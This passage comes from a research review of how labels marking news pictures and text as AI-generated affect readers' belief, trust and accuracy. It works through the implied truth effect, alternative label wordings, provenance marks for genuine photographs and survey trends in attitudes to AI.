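The lack of detected differences by party or experience with AI is not very informative either. The standard error for the AI label's average effect, compared with no label, was about 0.94 points. If half the participants used AI regularly and half did not, the standard error for the difference between the halves would be about twice that, or 1.9. The experiment could then reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, which is over half of the messages' persuasive effect.

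The choice of topics also limits how widely the result for politics applies. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately picked policies on which Americans are not polarised, so that the messages had a chance to persuade. In the experiments with posts by fictional NGOs, labels could reduce credibility among people far from the political centre, which suggests that politics can matter in other settings. A comparison of Democrats with Republicans could miss this difference between the political margins and the middle.

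Nationality made little difference in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which included about equal numbers of Americans and Europeans. The team compared 12 effects between the two groups. Two were stronger among Americans, but neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### What readers say about their own reactions

Readers say they react in opposite ways to the same kind of notice. WVXU (2026) reports on research by Lynn Walsh and Benjamin Toff that used disclosures of a few sentences in real news stories. In their survey, 42% of news consumers said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, 30% said more likely, and 28% said neither. If these answers are accurate, a small average drop in trust could hide a large loss among some readers and a gain among others. However, people can't observe how much they would have trusted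 the story without the notice, so their answers may reflect what they think of disclosure in principle.

In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held between December 2024 and February 2025, half of the 18 participants said they would view content more negatively if a label marked its picture as AI-generated. Some thought disclosing AI use could make a website or company less credible, because people might feel misled or prefer to support human artists. A few said they would not engage with content if they knew it came from AI.

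Most of the nine participants who would view labelled content more negatively did not dislike AI in general. On a short questionnaire about attitudes to AI, completed before the discussions, 16 of the 18 participants scored in the most favourable of the three ranges the researchers report, so at least seven of the nine were in that range.

Participants' objections depended on what AI was used for. They mentioned news and advertising as areas where disclosure could leave a bad impression, and humorous pictures as one where it might not. Art was given as an example of both. Someone can therefore enjoy an AI-generated joke, use a chatbot at work and still object to an AI picture in a news report.

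General questionnaires could therefore predict the belief penalty poorly. Lin and Zhang asked about AI's practicality, ethics, errors and social effects, but a question such as "Is it acceptable to illustrate a news story with an AI picture?" would be closer to the judgement readers make when they see a label. If specific objections matter more than general dislike, a study that measured only general dislike would underestimate the role of attitudes.

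The focus groups can't show how common these views are, or whether people who express them believe labelled claims less. The eighteen people who took part may also have influenced one another. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues suspect, based on these comments and earlier research, that aversion to AI made participants in their survey doubt true claims with labelled pictures.

The survey did not test this suspicion, and the researchers say the lack of a good reason for using an AI picture may also be a cause. To separate these causes, researchers could ask people what they think of AI pictures in news a few days before a similar survey, then vary whether each true post explains why it has no photograph. If aversion is a cause, the label should reduce belief more among people who object to such pictures, even when the post gives a good reason for using one.

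## Do labels leave readers better at telling true from false?

In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw AI labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none (average d′ of 0.41 versus 0.47). Labels helped people reject false claims with AI pictures, but also made them doubt true claims with AI pictures and believe more false claims with human-made ones. The overall difference is only just significant (p = 0.046). The survey used equal numbers of true and false claims, with AI and human-made pictures equally common for each, a mix that a real feed is unlikely to have. Whether labels help elsewhere depends on the mix of posts and on how readers interpret a missing label.

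### What a missing warning implies

Research on fact-check warnings had already shown that labels can affect posts that don't carry them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 political headlines, half of them true. In one group, six of the twelve false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. This group also rated the headlines without a warning 0.011 more accurate than a control group did, whether the headlines were true or false. This gain is the implied truth effect, in which readers take a missing warning as a sign that someone has checked the story and found it true.

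The inference can be reasonable. Suppose a reader gives a headline a probability π of being true, and believes that fact-checkers examine a share q of all headlines and put a warning on every false one they examine. The probability that a headline without a warning is true is then:

P(true | no warning) = π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − q)]

If a headline has a 0.5 probability of being true before fact-checking, the probability that an unmarked headline is true rises to 0.67 when fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, but only to 0.51 when they examine one in twenty. Readers who overestimate how much fact-checkers examine will trust unmarked headlines too much. The paper's full model allows for fact-checkers' mistakes and predicts an effect in the same direction.

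The model also predicts that the effect will disappear if fact-checkers mark the headlines they find true. Nobody has then examined the unmarked headlines, so their probability stays at π. Pennycook and colleagues tested this with 1,568 people who were willing to share political content on social media. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true ones. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing each kind of headline.

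| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | Both stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, people became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps more than reversed this, but also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines. Participants' own explanations fit the model. With "FALSE" stamps alone, 38.3% thought unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% when both stamps were used.

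Warnings can therefore increase overall belief in false headlines if too few of those headlines carry one. If s is the share of false headlines with a warning, average belief in false headlines falls only when s × 0.032 exceeds (1 − s) × 0.011, so fact-checkers must label about 26% of them. The same calculation with the sharing figures gives 32%. Fact-checkers may well fall short of this, since inventing a story takes much less work than checking one.

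### Unlabelled pictures

The implied authenticity effect is the equivalent for AI labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users, who each saw 12 posts in Instagram's style. Six posts had genuine news photographs, and six had pictures generated or altered with AI. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, carried a label, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other.

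The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of the pictures that carried it by 0.27 SD (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42), and the "Misleading" label had almost the same effect. In the groups that saw labels, the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 SD (0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the size of the drop for pictures labelled "AI-generated". The much larger study in *The Unintended Consequences* also found a rise, but *It Works When It Works* found almost no total effect, and Altay and Gilardi found none for headlines.

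Pawelczyk and colleagues asked participants, "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?" This question covers only the scene in the image, not other claims in the same post. One AI picture showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after his fight with Jake Paul. The fight was real but the scene with the flag was not, so "no" was the correct answer, even though a caption saying that Tyson had fought Paul would have been true.

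Labels helped people judge the scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI pictures by 0.091, while unlabelled AI pictures gained 0.011 and genuine photographs gained 0.024. Half the AI pictures had labels, so the average for all AI pictures fell by 0.040, and the gap between genuine and AI pictures widened by about 0.064. The gain for unlabelled AI pictures was not significant, and the sample was too small to establish that genuine photographs gained more than unlabelled AI pictures.

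However, the photographs all showed real events and the AI pictures showed invented or altered scenes, so people could do better just by distrusting labelled pictures and trusting the rest. The experiment included no true posts made with AI or false posts made by humans, where this habit fails.

If AI fabrications were the only concern, even patchy labelling would be worthwhile. With a loss of 0.091 for labelled pictures and a gain of 0.019 for unlabelled ones, labels lower the average perceived authenticity of fabricated pictures once platforms label more than about 17% of them. But the fact-checking model suggests that the gain for unlabelled pictures should grow as readers come to believe that platforms catch nearly all fabrications, which would make the few they miss more convincing.

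Greater trust in unlabelled pictures can also carry over to the claims beside them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that their participants may have believed more false claims with human-made pictures because they expected the platform to label every false claim. Alternatively, labels may draw people's attention to AI and make them less alert to older tricks such as a misleading caption. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but in both cases the additional false beliefs come from posts that an AI labelling system isn't designed to deal with.

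### When labels help and when they hurt

The next table shows how often a typical participant judged a typical post correctly in the control group and in the group with correct labels. The percentages are approximate because they are estimated from the rounded coefficients of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' regression.

| Kind of post | Correct without labels | Correct with labels | Change in points |
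|---|---|---|---|
| AI/false | 84% | 88% | +4 |
| AI/true | 45% | 37% | −8 |
| human/false | 72% | 68% | −4 |
| human/true | 35% | 37% | +2 (not significant) |

With equal numbers of each kind of post, labels lower accuracy by 1.5 points, or 15 correct judgements per 1,000. To test other mixes, imagine two feeds of 1,000 posts, each with 600 true claims and 400 false ones, and with 300 AI pictures and 700 human-made ones. In the first, a hoax feed, 280 of the AI pictures accompany false claims. In the second, a newsroom feed whose publishers routinely use AI illustrations, 240 accompany true claims. For each kind of post, multiplying the number of posts by the change in accuracy gives the number of correct judgements that labels add or remove.

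| Kind of post | Hoax feed: posts | Hoax feed: change | Newsroom feed: posts | Newsroom feed: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI/false | 280 | +11.2 | 60 | +2.4 |
| AI/true | 20 | −1.6 | 240 | −19.2 |
| human/false | 120 | −4.8 | 340 | −13.6 |
| human/true | 580 | +11.6 | 360 | +7.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | +16.4 | 1,000 | −23.2 |

Labels make readers better at telling true from false in the hoax feed and worse at it in the newsroom feed. Much of the gain in the hoax feed comes from true posts written by humans, where the change in accuracy could be due to chance. If that change is excluded, labels add only about 5 correct judgements in the hoax feed and remove about 30 in the newsroom feed.

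Labels may not help even when AI pictures are much more common on false posts than on true ones. In the feed used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule, 80 of the 400 false posts and 30 of the 600 true posts have AI pictures, so readers have good reason to doubt a labelled post. By the same calculation, labels would reduce the number of correct judgements in that feed by 0.6 per 1,000, or by 12 per 1,000 without the uncertain gain for true posts with human-made pictures. The other 320 false posts have human-made pictures, and labelling the AI pictures makes those posts more believable.

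If we ignore the change for human/true posts, labels improve accuracy only when:

AI/false posts > human/false posts + 2 × AI/true posts

AI pictures must therefore accompany more than half of all false posts, and a larger share if they also accompany true posts. This condition is hard to meet, because people can still mislead others by putting a new caption on an old photograph.

Readers would probably respond to labels differently in the two feeds, but the calculation assumes they respond the same way. If readers eventually find out which claims were true, those who keep seeing labels on accurate news in the newsroom feed might stop treating them as a warning, while those in the hoax feed might learn to rely on them more. The example may therefore exaggerate the harm in the newsroom feed and understate the benefit in the hoax feed.

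The gain of 16 correct judgements in the hoax feed also depends on the platform labelling every AI picture. If the platform misses half of the AI/false posts, and accuracy on the missed posts falls by 4 points, as it did for human/false posts, the gain shrinks to 5.

The estimates come from only six posts of each kind. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough AI/true posts on fact-checking sites, so they took false posts with AI pictures and rewrote the captions to make the claims true. The 8-point loss may be different for pictures that newsrooms commission for their own stories. For AI/false posts, the raw figures show a slightly smaller benefit than the regression does, with 84.9% correct with a label and 82.1% without one.

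### Are some mistakes worse than others?

Counting correct judgements gives every mistake equal weight, but believing a fabrication may do more harm than doubting a true story. Someone who wrongly doubts that Lady Gaga will appear in *Wednesday* loses very little, but an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a dip in the stock market, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note. Labels could therefore be worthwhile even if they lower overall accuracy.

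To include this in the calculation, let k be the harm of believing one false claim, measured in wrongly doubted true claims. The net benefit of labels per 1,000 posts is then:

- hoax feed: 6.4k + 10.0
- newsroom feed: −11.2k − 12.0

Raising k strengthens the case for labels in the hoax feed but weakens it in the newsroom feed. The argument assumes that labels make readers doubt some truths but reject more falsehoods. In the newsroom feed, labels make readers doubt more truths and believe more falsehoods, because they raise belief in 340 false posts with human-made pictures and lower it in only 60 with AI pictures.

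The argument for labels could still work if AI fabrications were especially harmful, more so than other false posts. That is plausible for some pictures, since AI can show a disaster that no photographer could have found or staged. But in the newsroom feed, believing a false AI-generated post would have to be more than ten times as harmful as any other mistake for labels to do as much good as harm.

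Doubting true claims also does harm, and readers already doubt many of them. Participants in the survey believed fewer than half of the true claims even without labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 papers, which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. One focus group worried that wrong labels on historical photographs could lead people to question events such as the Holocaust or the 9/11 attacks.

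### Reasons to label that don't depend on accuracy

Among survey participants who had seen "AI-generated" labels, 75.7% said they would like them on real platforms and 13.5% were against. This matters for policy because people can reasonably want to know where a picture came from, whether or not it helps them judge the news.

Participants' answers are weaker evidence that labels protect them. They answered before the debriefing told them which posts were false, so they hadn't seen how the labels affected their judgements. In the group where every AI picture had a label, 67.3% wrongly said they had noticed AI pictures without one, although the question may have prompted some of these answers. Höltervennhoff and colleagues worry that people who count on labels to protect less experienced relatives will overestimate that protection.

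Knowing where a picture came from also matters for reasons unrelated to whether a news claim is true. Focus group participants said labels could distinguish artists' work from AI output and correct unrealistic expectations that artificial pictures create. An accurate label serves both purposes even when the claim beside the picture is true. Feng and colleagues found that provenance records, which give more detail than a label, can also help people spot deception, although the claims in their experiment were about the pictures themselves.

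These benefits justify telling readers how a picture was made, but the labels still reduce belief in true claims. Platforms might reduce the side effects by marking genuine photographs as well. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when signed metadata confirm a video's origin, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label, by analogy with the "TRUE" stamps that removed the implied truth effect. Unlike a "TRUE" stamp, however, a camera notice confirms only that the recording is genuine, not that the claim is true.

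## Can different wording or an explanation avoid the penalty?

Nobody has yet shown that a reworded or longer label stops readers from doubting true claims that appear with AI pictures. Readers respond better to some wordings and explanations than to others, but most experiments measured trust in a news outlet or the credibility of a text. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the largest comparison of labels on pictures, did measure belief in claims, but all its pictures were misleading, so it can't show how much a label reduces belief in true claims.

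### Process labels and harm labels

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, each of whom saw a single post. In the October 2023 experiment, 3,223 people saw a post with no label or with one of four labels modelled on platforms' own labels and policies. The "AI-generated" label described only how the content was made. The "False" label stated that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the picture, while the "Artificial" and "Manipulated" labels stated in different words that someone had altered it. Participants first said how likely they were to share the post or engage with it in other ways. They then did an unrelated task to take their minds off the label before rating their belief in the post's main claims.

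The December 2023 experiment, with 4,356 people, combined two label parts in a 3 × 2 design. The process part was a notice that the image was "edited or digitally altered", a notice that it was "generated using artificial intelligence", or nothing. The harm part was a warning that the image "could mislead people", or nothing. This produced six versions of each post, including one with no label.

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief (SD) |
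|---|---|---|
| October | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| October | Artificial | about −0.20 |
| October | False | −0.23 |
| October | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| December | Altered | about −0.17 |
| December | Could mislead | about −0.21 |
| December | AI-generated | about −0.23 |
| December | Altered, could mislead | −0.28 |
| December | AI-generated, could mislead | −0.34 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages and regression coefficients that Wittenberg and colleagues report. For example, the AI notice lowered belief by 0.18 SD on average across posts with and without the harm warning, and the interaction between the notice and the warning was +0.10, so the notice lowered belief by about 0.23 SD on its own and by 0.13 SD beside the warning.

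In October, the "AI-generated" label had a milder effect than "Manipulated", but not a significantly milder one than "False". In December, it lowered belief about as much as an explicit warning that the picture could mislead. A platform therefore can't count on readers to stay neutral when it chooses a neutral label about how content was made over one that warns of harm.

Participants also rated how much the label helped them understand whether the content was true or false. In December, they rated "AI-generated" 0.21 SD more helpful than "could mislead". Inferring from the "AI-generated" label that a post was false was mostly sound for these posts, because their claims depended on what the pictures seemed to show, but the same inference would be wrong for the Lady Gaga post.

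The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on willingness to share in either experiment (−0.04 and −0.07 SD), whereas the other three October labels all reduced it. If the same holds for true posts, a process label would reduce belief in them more than it would reduce sharing.

A platform could reserve harm labels for misleading AI pictures and give all other AI pictures a plain process label. Readers who knew both labels might then take the plain one to mean that nobody had found a problem with the post, which would shrink the penalty for AI/true posts. But they would make the same inference about any AI/false post that the fact-checkers had missed, just as readers believed unmarked false headlines more when others were stamped "FALSE". The experiments couldn't test this, because no participant saw more than one post.

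### Milder words for AI's role

Labels such as "AI-assisted" indicate that a person did part of the work. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* summarises an experiment by Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger that compared "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced". The 415 Americans in the analysis each read a short fashion story from Reuters or a company blog, with one of the three labels near the headline and a footnote explaining the AI involvement. They rated how believable, accurate and authentic the message was, which is close to asking whether they believed it.

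On a seven-point scale, the message scored 5.03 with "AI-influenced", 4.41 with "AI-assisted" and 3.85 with "AI-generated". The 1.18-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 20% of the scale, five times the drop that Altay and Gilardi found between unlabelled and labelled headlines in their first experiment. The footnote probably made the wording hard to ignore, and the team excluded 85 people who misremembered the label or the type of outlet. The wording should make less difference in an ordinary feed, where many readers barely glance at a label.

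The experiment had no unlabelled version, so it can't show whether "AI-influenced" avoids the penalty or only reduces it. The three labels did not differ significantly in their effect on the credibility of the source, so a study that measured only trust in the outlet would have missed the wording's effect on the credibility of the message.

Preliminary results in *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) suggest that the timing of disclosure matters. In the experiment, with 997 people, a byline at the top that named AI, alone or with a human, did not significantly lower credibility compared with a human byline. Credibility fell when readers found out about the AI only later. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the upfront bylines may still carry a small penalty. If timing matters for pictures too, a label that a platform adds after a post has spread could lower credibility more than the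 same label from the publisher at the start.

Neither experiment labelled a picture, and milder wording would often be inaccurate for pictures. A newsroom can honestly call a picture "AI-assisted" if it used an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a photograph, but not if it generated the whole picture from a prompt. For a fully generated picture, the honest way to narrow the label is to say what it does not cover, for instance "Picture generated by AI, text written by a journalist". Altay and Gilardi's definitions of "AI-generated" suggest that this could help, but their study tested labels on headlines.

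### A reason for using an AI picture

Publishers could also explain why a story uses an AI-generated image. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, tested this in an online experiment with 1,171 people. They compared real news photographs with AI-generated images that came with either a simple disclaimer or one of two reasons for using AI, which were to protect victims' privacy or to save the newsroom money. People responded more favourably to the privacy reason than to the cost reason or the disclaimer. But AI images lowered trust in news organisations and acceptance of AI in journalism compared with photographs, whichever disclosure they came with.

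The cost reason also explains why the picture exists, so if readers only wanted an explanation, either reason should have helped. Li and Lu instead attribute the responses to perceived legitimacy, or whether readers see the conduct as proper. Schilke and Reimann found that the same perception explains why people who disclose AI use are trusted less. Li and Lu also found that the effect of a disclosure depended on people's existing attitudes to AI, so a good reason may persuade some audiences but not others.

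These outcomes concern the outlet and the technology, not belief in the story. Belief might respond more strongly than trust does, because a privacy reason contains information about the event. A newsroom that says it is protecting victims implies that there are victims and that it knows who they are. A dishonest outlet could imply the same thing about a false story, so an experiment on belief should attach the privacy reason to false stories as well as true ones.

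Many true stories offer no such reason. In the announcement about Lady Gaga, for example, nobody needs protection, and the honest explanation might be that the studio had not yet released any pictures from the new season. Li and Lu's comparison of privacy with cost suggests that readers care about the quality of a reason, so researchers would need to test an ordinary explanation like this one separately.

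### More detail about what AI did

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long disclosures on news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. The short version was a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The long version listed the tasks AI had performed, stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

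The team recruited 40 people and analysed the answers of 34, excluding six who had missed or not read a disclosure. Everyone first read four articles without any disclosure. Each person then read eight more, either all with one-line disclosures or all with detailed ones. After each article they could spend a token to see its source, and after each set of four they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

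| Average result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Tokens spent on sources, per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The fall in trust came from lifestyle articles, where the average was 9.94 without a disclosure and 9.18 with a detailed one. Trust in political articles hardly changed. The detailed disclosure did not raise trust even though it mentioned human review, which ought to reassure readers who assume full automation. Perhaps the list of AI's tasks outweighed that reassurance. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed version, and 15 suggested a short notice that readers could expand.

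The one-line group subscribed in 14 of 32 decisions and the detailed group in 10 of 36, so different choices by a few people could erase the gap. Participants always read the articles without a disclosure first, so boredom or growing familiarity could explain part of any later change. In the trust questionnaire, participants judged whether an article was fair, unbiased and accurate, but did not report whether they believed a particular claim.

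For pictures, the closest evidence is *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, an experiment in which 105 students saw six AI pictures with labels at three levels of detail. The basic label read "AI-generated", the moderate one added a description of the image and the name of the AI model, and the fullest one also warned that the image might not accurately represent real events. On a five-point scale, students rated the fullest label 0.70 points clearer and 1.15 points more informative than the basic one. The level of detail did not significantly affect how believable or manipulated the pictures seemed, or students' willingness to share them.

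With about 210 ratings for each level, the experiment would probably have missed differences in believability smaller than a quarter of a point. Every AI picture had a label, so the results can't show whether any version avoids a penalty. They suggest that a platform can explain more about a picture without making it much less believable. The students also wanted different information: 40% emphasised technical details such as the tool or model, 24% wanted to know whether AI had made all or part of the image, and 15% emphasised its purpose, such as satire or education.

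More detailed labels also take up more space, and people can only learn from a label they notice. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) showed 2,472 Canadians copies of their own Facebook feeds with two AI-generated posts inserted. The posts had no label, a small disclaimer, or a full-screen notice that participants had to click away. Among those who remembered a post, neither label changed how accurate they thought it was or how likely they were to share it. The full-screen notice stopped some people from seeing the posts. For one post, the share of participants who remembered it was 67% without a label and 43% with the notice.

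That result doesn't show that small labels are harmless to true claims, because most people probably didn't notice the disclaimer. When asked how well the labelling had informed them that the content came from AI, 39% of people called it effective, both among those who saw a small disclaimer and among those who saw no label. A label that avoids the penalty only because readers miss it also fails to tell them that the content came from AI. The full-screen notice has a different drawback for a true AI-generated post. It may leave belief unchanged among people who click through, but more than a third of the potential audience never sees the news.

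### Crediting the altered parts

The most detailed kind of disclosure marks which parts of an image AI changed. LeeYouk built a trial social media feed, called Unspectacular Feed, in which creators outline the altered regions and can state the technique, purpose, model and prompt. Viewers can open this record and can choose to see the altered regions blurred, with the creator's explanation on top.

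Such crediting could help with partly edited photographs. If a newsroom has used AI to clean up the sky above a real fire, a plain "AI-generated" label makes the whole photograph suspect, while a credit that marks only the sky as edited lets readers still treat the flames as evidence. For a fully generated picture, precise credits can only confirm that no part of it records the event.

Fifteen viewers tried the feed with nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, three of which had original images. They rated their comfort with each post's disclosure and their trust that the image was authentic. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but distrusted the image. A generated picture of a world leader averaged 3.53 out of 5 for comfort and 1.73 for trust. An AI-enhanced photograph of graves averaged 3.87 for comfort and 3.47 for trust, though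 one viewer trusted that post less because the editing seemed unnecessary.

Detailed credits evidently didn't make viewers trust the picture, and they shouldn't when AI had invented the scene. The trial had no group with ordinary labels, so it can't show whether detailed credits work better than "AI-generated". Viewers also rated the images, not the claims beside them.

Creators also struggled to mark their pictures consistently. Of the fifteen who uploaded the same fully generated airstrike image, six marked nearly all of it as AI-generated, three marked part of it, and six marked nothing. On a real platform, viewers could mistake the unmarked part of such an image for a genuine photograph, so the implied authenticity effect could occur within a single picture.

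### Saying whether someone checked the claim

All these remedies describe the picture, the text or AI's role in making them. Another proposal is for the label to address separately whether the story is true, which may be what readers want to know. It could say, for example, "Picture: AI-generated. Story: checked by our editors." Nobody appears to have tested such a notice on true news posts with AI pictures.

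Many newsrooms already do something similar for photographs and video. According to Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet*, they routinely add a line such as "We have verified the validity of this image or footage" when they share other people's material. But anyone on the internet can claim to have verified an image, as the article points out. Newsrooms also couldn't use this line for an AI illustration of a true story, because they would have to vouch for the story rather than the image.

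A check mark from an independent fact-checker would be harder to fake, but it would also affect how likely posts without one seem to be true. In the invented feed used earlier, 30 of the 110 posts with AI labels are true (27%). Suppose fact-checkers examine half of these posts, find 15 true and 40 false, and mark only the true ones. That leaves 15 true and 80 false posts unmarked, so as far as a reader can tell, an unmarked post has a 15/95 chance of being true, or 16%. If the checkers also mark the 40 false posts as false, the chance returns to 27%.

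Platforms would therefore need to publish both kinds of result to avoid shifting the penalty from checked true posts to unchecked ones. This takes far more work than labelling AI pictures, because people usually have to investigate a claim, whereas software can read a file's metadata. A note from the publisher takes less work and could cover every story it prints, but how much it helps will depend on whether readers trust the publisher. An experiment could vary who vouches for the story, and should include false posts with the same note to see whether readers become too trusting.

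### Marks for genuine photographs

Certifying real photographs takes the opposite approach by telling readers which pictures they can accept as records. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes how the broadcaster's journalists examine an image's metadata, compare locations and weather, and search for other copies online. The BBC's content credentials show readers how it carried out these checks. The credentials give more than a file's history, because if the weather in a picture matches the weather on the day, that is evidence that the picture shows what the story says.

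Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran the largest test of such marks in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. In late 2024, 6,114 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway each looked at six previews of news articles, mostly about finance and economics. Three came from a highly trusted outlet, such as BBC News, and three from a less trusted one, such as The Sun. The photographs had no mark, a small logo, a note of the source, date and place, or a full record that also covered verification and editing. The table shows the gains over no mark, on seven-point scales.

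| Mark on the photograph | Credibility of the outlet's images | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source, date and place | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full record | +0.77 | +0.50 |

More detail increased trust here, whereas more detail about AI's work lowered trust or left it unchanged, so readers probably don't just dislike long notices. A record of who took a photograph and where gives readers a reason to accept it, while a list of the tasks AI performed gives them a reason to doubt. A small mark may have little effect, though. The logo alone did not raise trust in the American outlets, and in the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, an agency credit only slightly reduced the share of people who mistook a real photograph for an AI picture.

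Trattner and colleagues displayed the records prominently and made up some of the details when the originals were unavailable. They measured the credibility of images and trust in outlets, not belief in the articles' claims. They also left out generated images, so the experiment can't show what happens to a true AI-generated post when genuine photographs around it carry a mark. The penalty might be larger, since readers would see that the post has a label and lacks the mark on nearby photographs.

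Certifying real photographs would help most with AI fabrications that platforms fail to label, because a missing AI label would no longer be the only sign that a picture is real. It would not help against a real photograph with a false caption, and could make the caption more convincing. A test would need to show people certified photographs with both true and false claims, along with AI-generated posts that make true claims, and ask whether they believe the claims.

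## Will the aversion fade as AI content becomes ordinary?

Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran their survey in April 2025 and suggest that a similar one could turn out differently in a few years. If readers doubt labelled posts only because AI-generated content puts them off, their doubt may fade as such content becomes normal. Four changes could affect the belief penalty:

- readers get used to AI pictures and dislike them less
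- honest publishers use AI pictures more, so a label becomes weaker evidence that a claim is false
- readers see so many labels that they stop noticing them
- fakes and shoddy AI content make readers more hostile

The penalty for AI labels would shrink if readers got used to AI content, saw it used honestly or stopped noticing the labels, and would grow if readers became more hostile to AI. So far, people use AI much more than they did but are no more comfortable with AI pictures in the news. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tracks the penalty itself over several years.

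### People use AI more but don't like it more

Opinion surveys show trends best when the questions are worded the same way each time. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) compares answers from about 12,000 people in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025, across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Share of respondents who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
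| Use generative AI every week | 18% | 34% |
| Think journalists often or always use AI to create a realistic image when there is no photograph | 28% | 32% |
| Are comfortable with that use | 27% | 26% |
| Think journalists often or always use AI for generic illustrations | 30% | 36% |
| Are comfortable with that use | 35% | 35% |

Comfort with AI pictures stayed flat over a year in which weekly use of AI almost doubled, while comfort with news made entirely by human journalists rose by 4 points to 62%. This suggests that familiarity doesn't soften dislike quickly, but a year is a short time, and someone who uses a chatbot for work may rarely see an AI picture in the news. Comfort with AI-written headlines rose from 38% to 41%, so people may come to accept some uses of AI in journalism before others.

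A longer survey series covers attitudes to AI in general. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in summer 2023, then barely changed, and was 52% in June 2026. Yet the share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The size of that increase is less certain because the wording of the ChatGPT question changed.

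Young adults fit least well with the idea that people come to accept AI as they get used to it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that most Americans under 30 say they use chatbots, yet the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Much of this concern may have nothing to do with pictures, and someone who fears for their job can still believe a news post with a labelled picture. In the same survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

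Some experimental evidence suggests that the aversion would weaken if attitudes to AI improved. In *Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, readers with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend stories labelled as AI-written, while those with more positive attitudes showed little or no penalty. In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, the penalty was smaller among people who had first read an introduction to generative AI. But a short introduction is very different from years of exposure, and the team lists repeated labelling and growing public familiarity as questions for future research.

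Familiarity might also not remove every reason for the penalty. In the fiction study, people thought a story had taken much less time to write and refine when it carried an AI label, and those who thought so tended to enjoy it less. Someone who has made AI pictures knows how little time they can take, so experience could strengthen that belief. If readers treat low effort as a sign that nobody checked the facts, getting used to AI won't be enough to remove their doubt.

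### When would a label stop being evidence about the claim?

Readers could keep their dislike of AI and still have less reason to doubt labelled posts. In the invented feed used earlier, a label should lower the chance that a post is true from 60% to 27%, because AI pictures are four times as common on false posts as on true ones. Bayes' rule is easier to extend when written with odds, the chance that a post is true divided by the chance that it is false:

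odds after the label = odds before the label × (share of true posts with a label / share of false posts with a label)

In the next table, the two shares change, but 60% of posts in the feed are still true and the platform still labels every AI picture.

| True posts with AI pictures | False posts with AI pictures | Chance that a labelled post is true | Chance that an unlabelled post is true |
|---|---|---|---|
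| 5% | 20% | 27% | 64% |
| 10% | 20% | 43% | 63% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 27% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

AI pictures can become ordinary without making the penalty for labelled posts any less justified. If their share rises from 5% to 20% of true posts and from 20% to 80% of false ones, readers have exactly as much reason to doubt a labelled post as before, because AI pictures are still four times as common on false posts. Readers also have more reason to trust an unlabelled post. If AI pictures are equally common on true and false posts, the label is no evidence about the claim and shouldn't change belief, however common the pictures are.

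Even with equal shares, a label could still lower belief among readers who would otherwise have treated the picture as photographic evidence.

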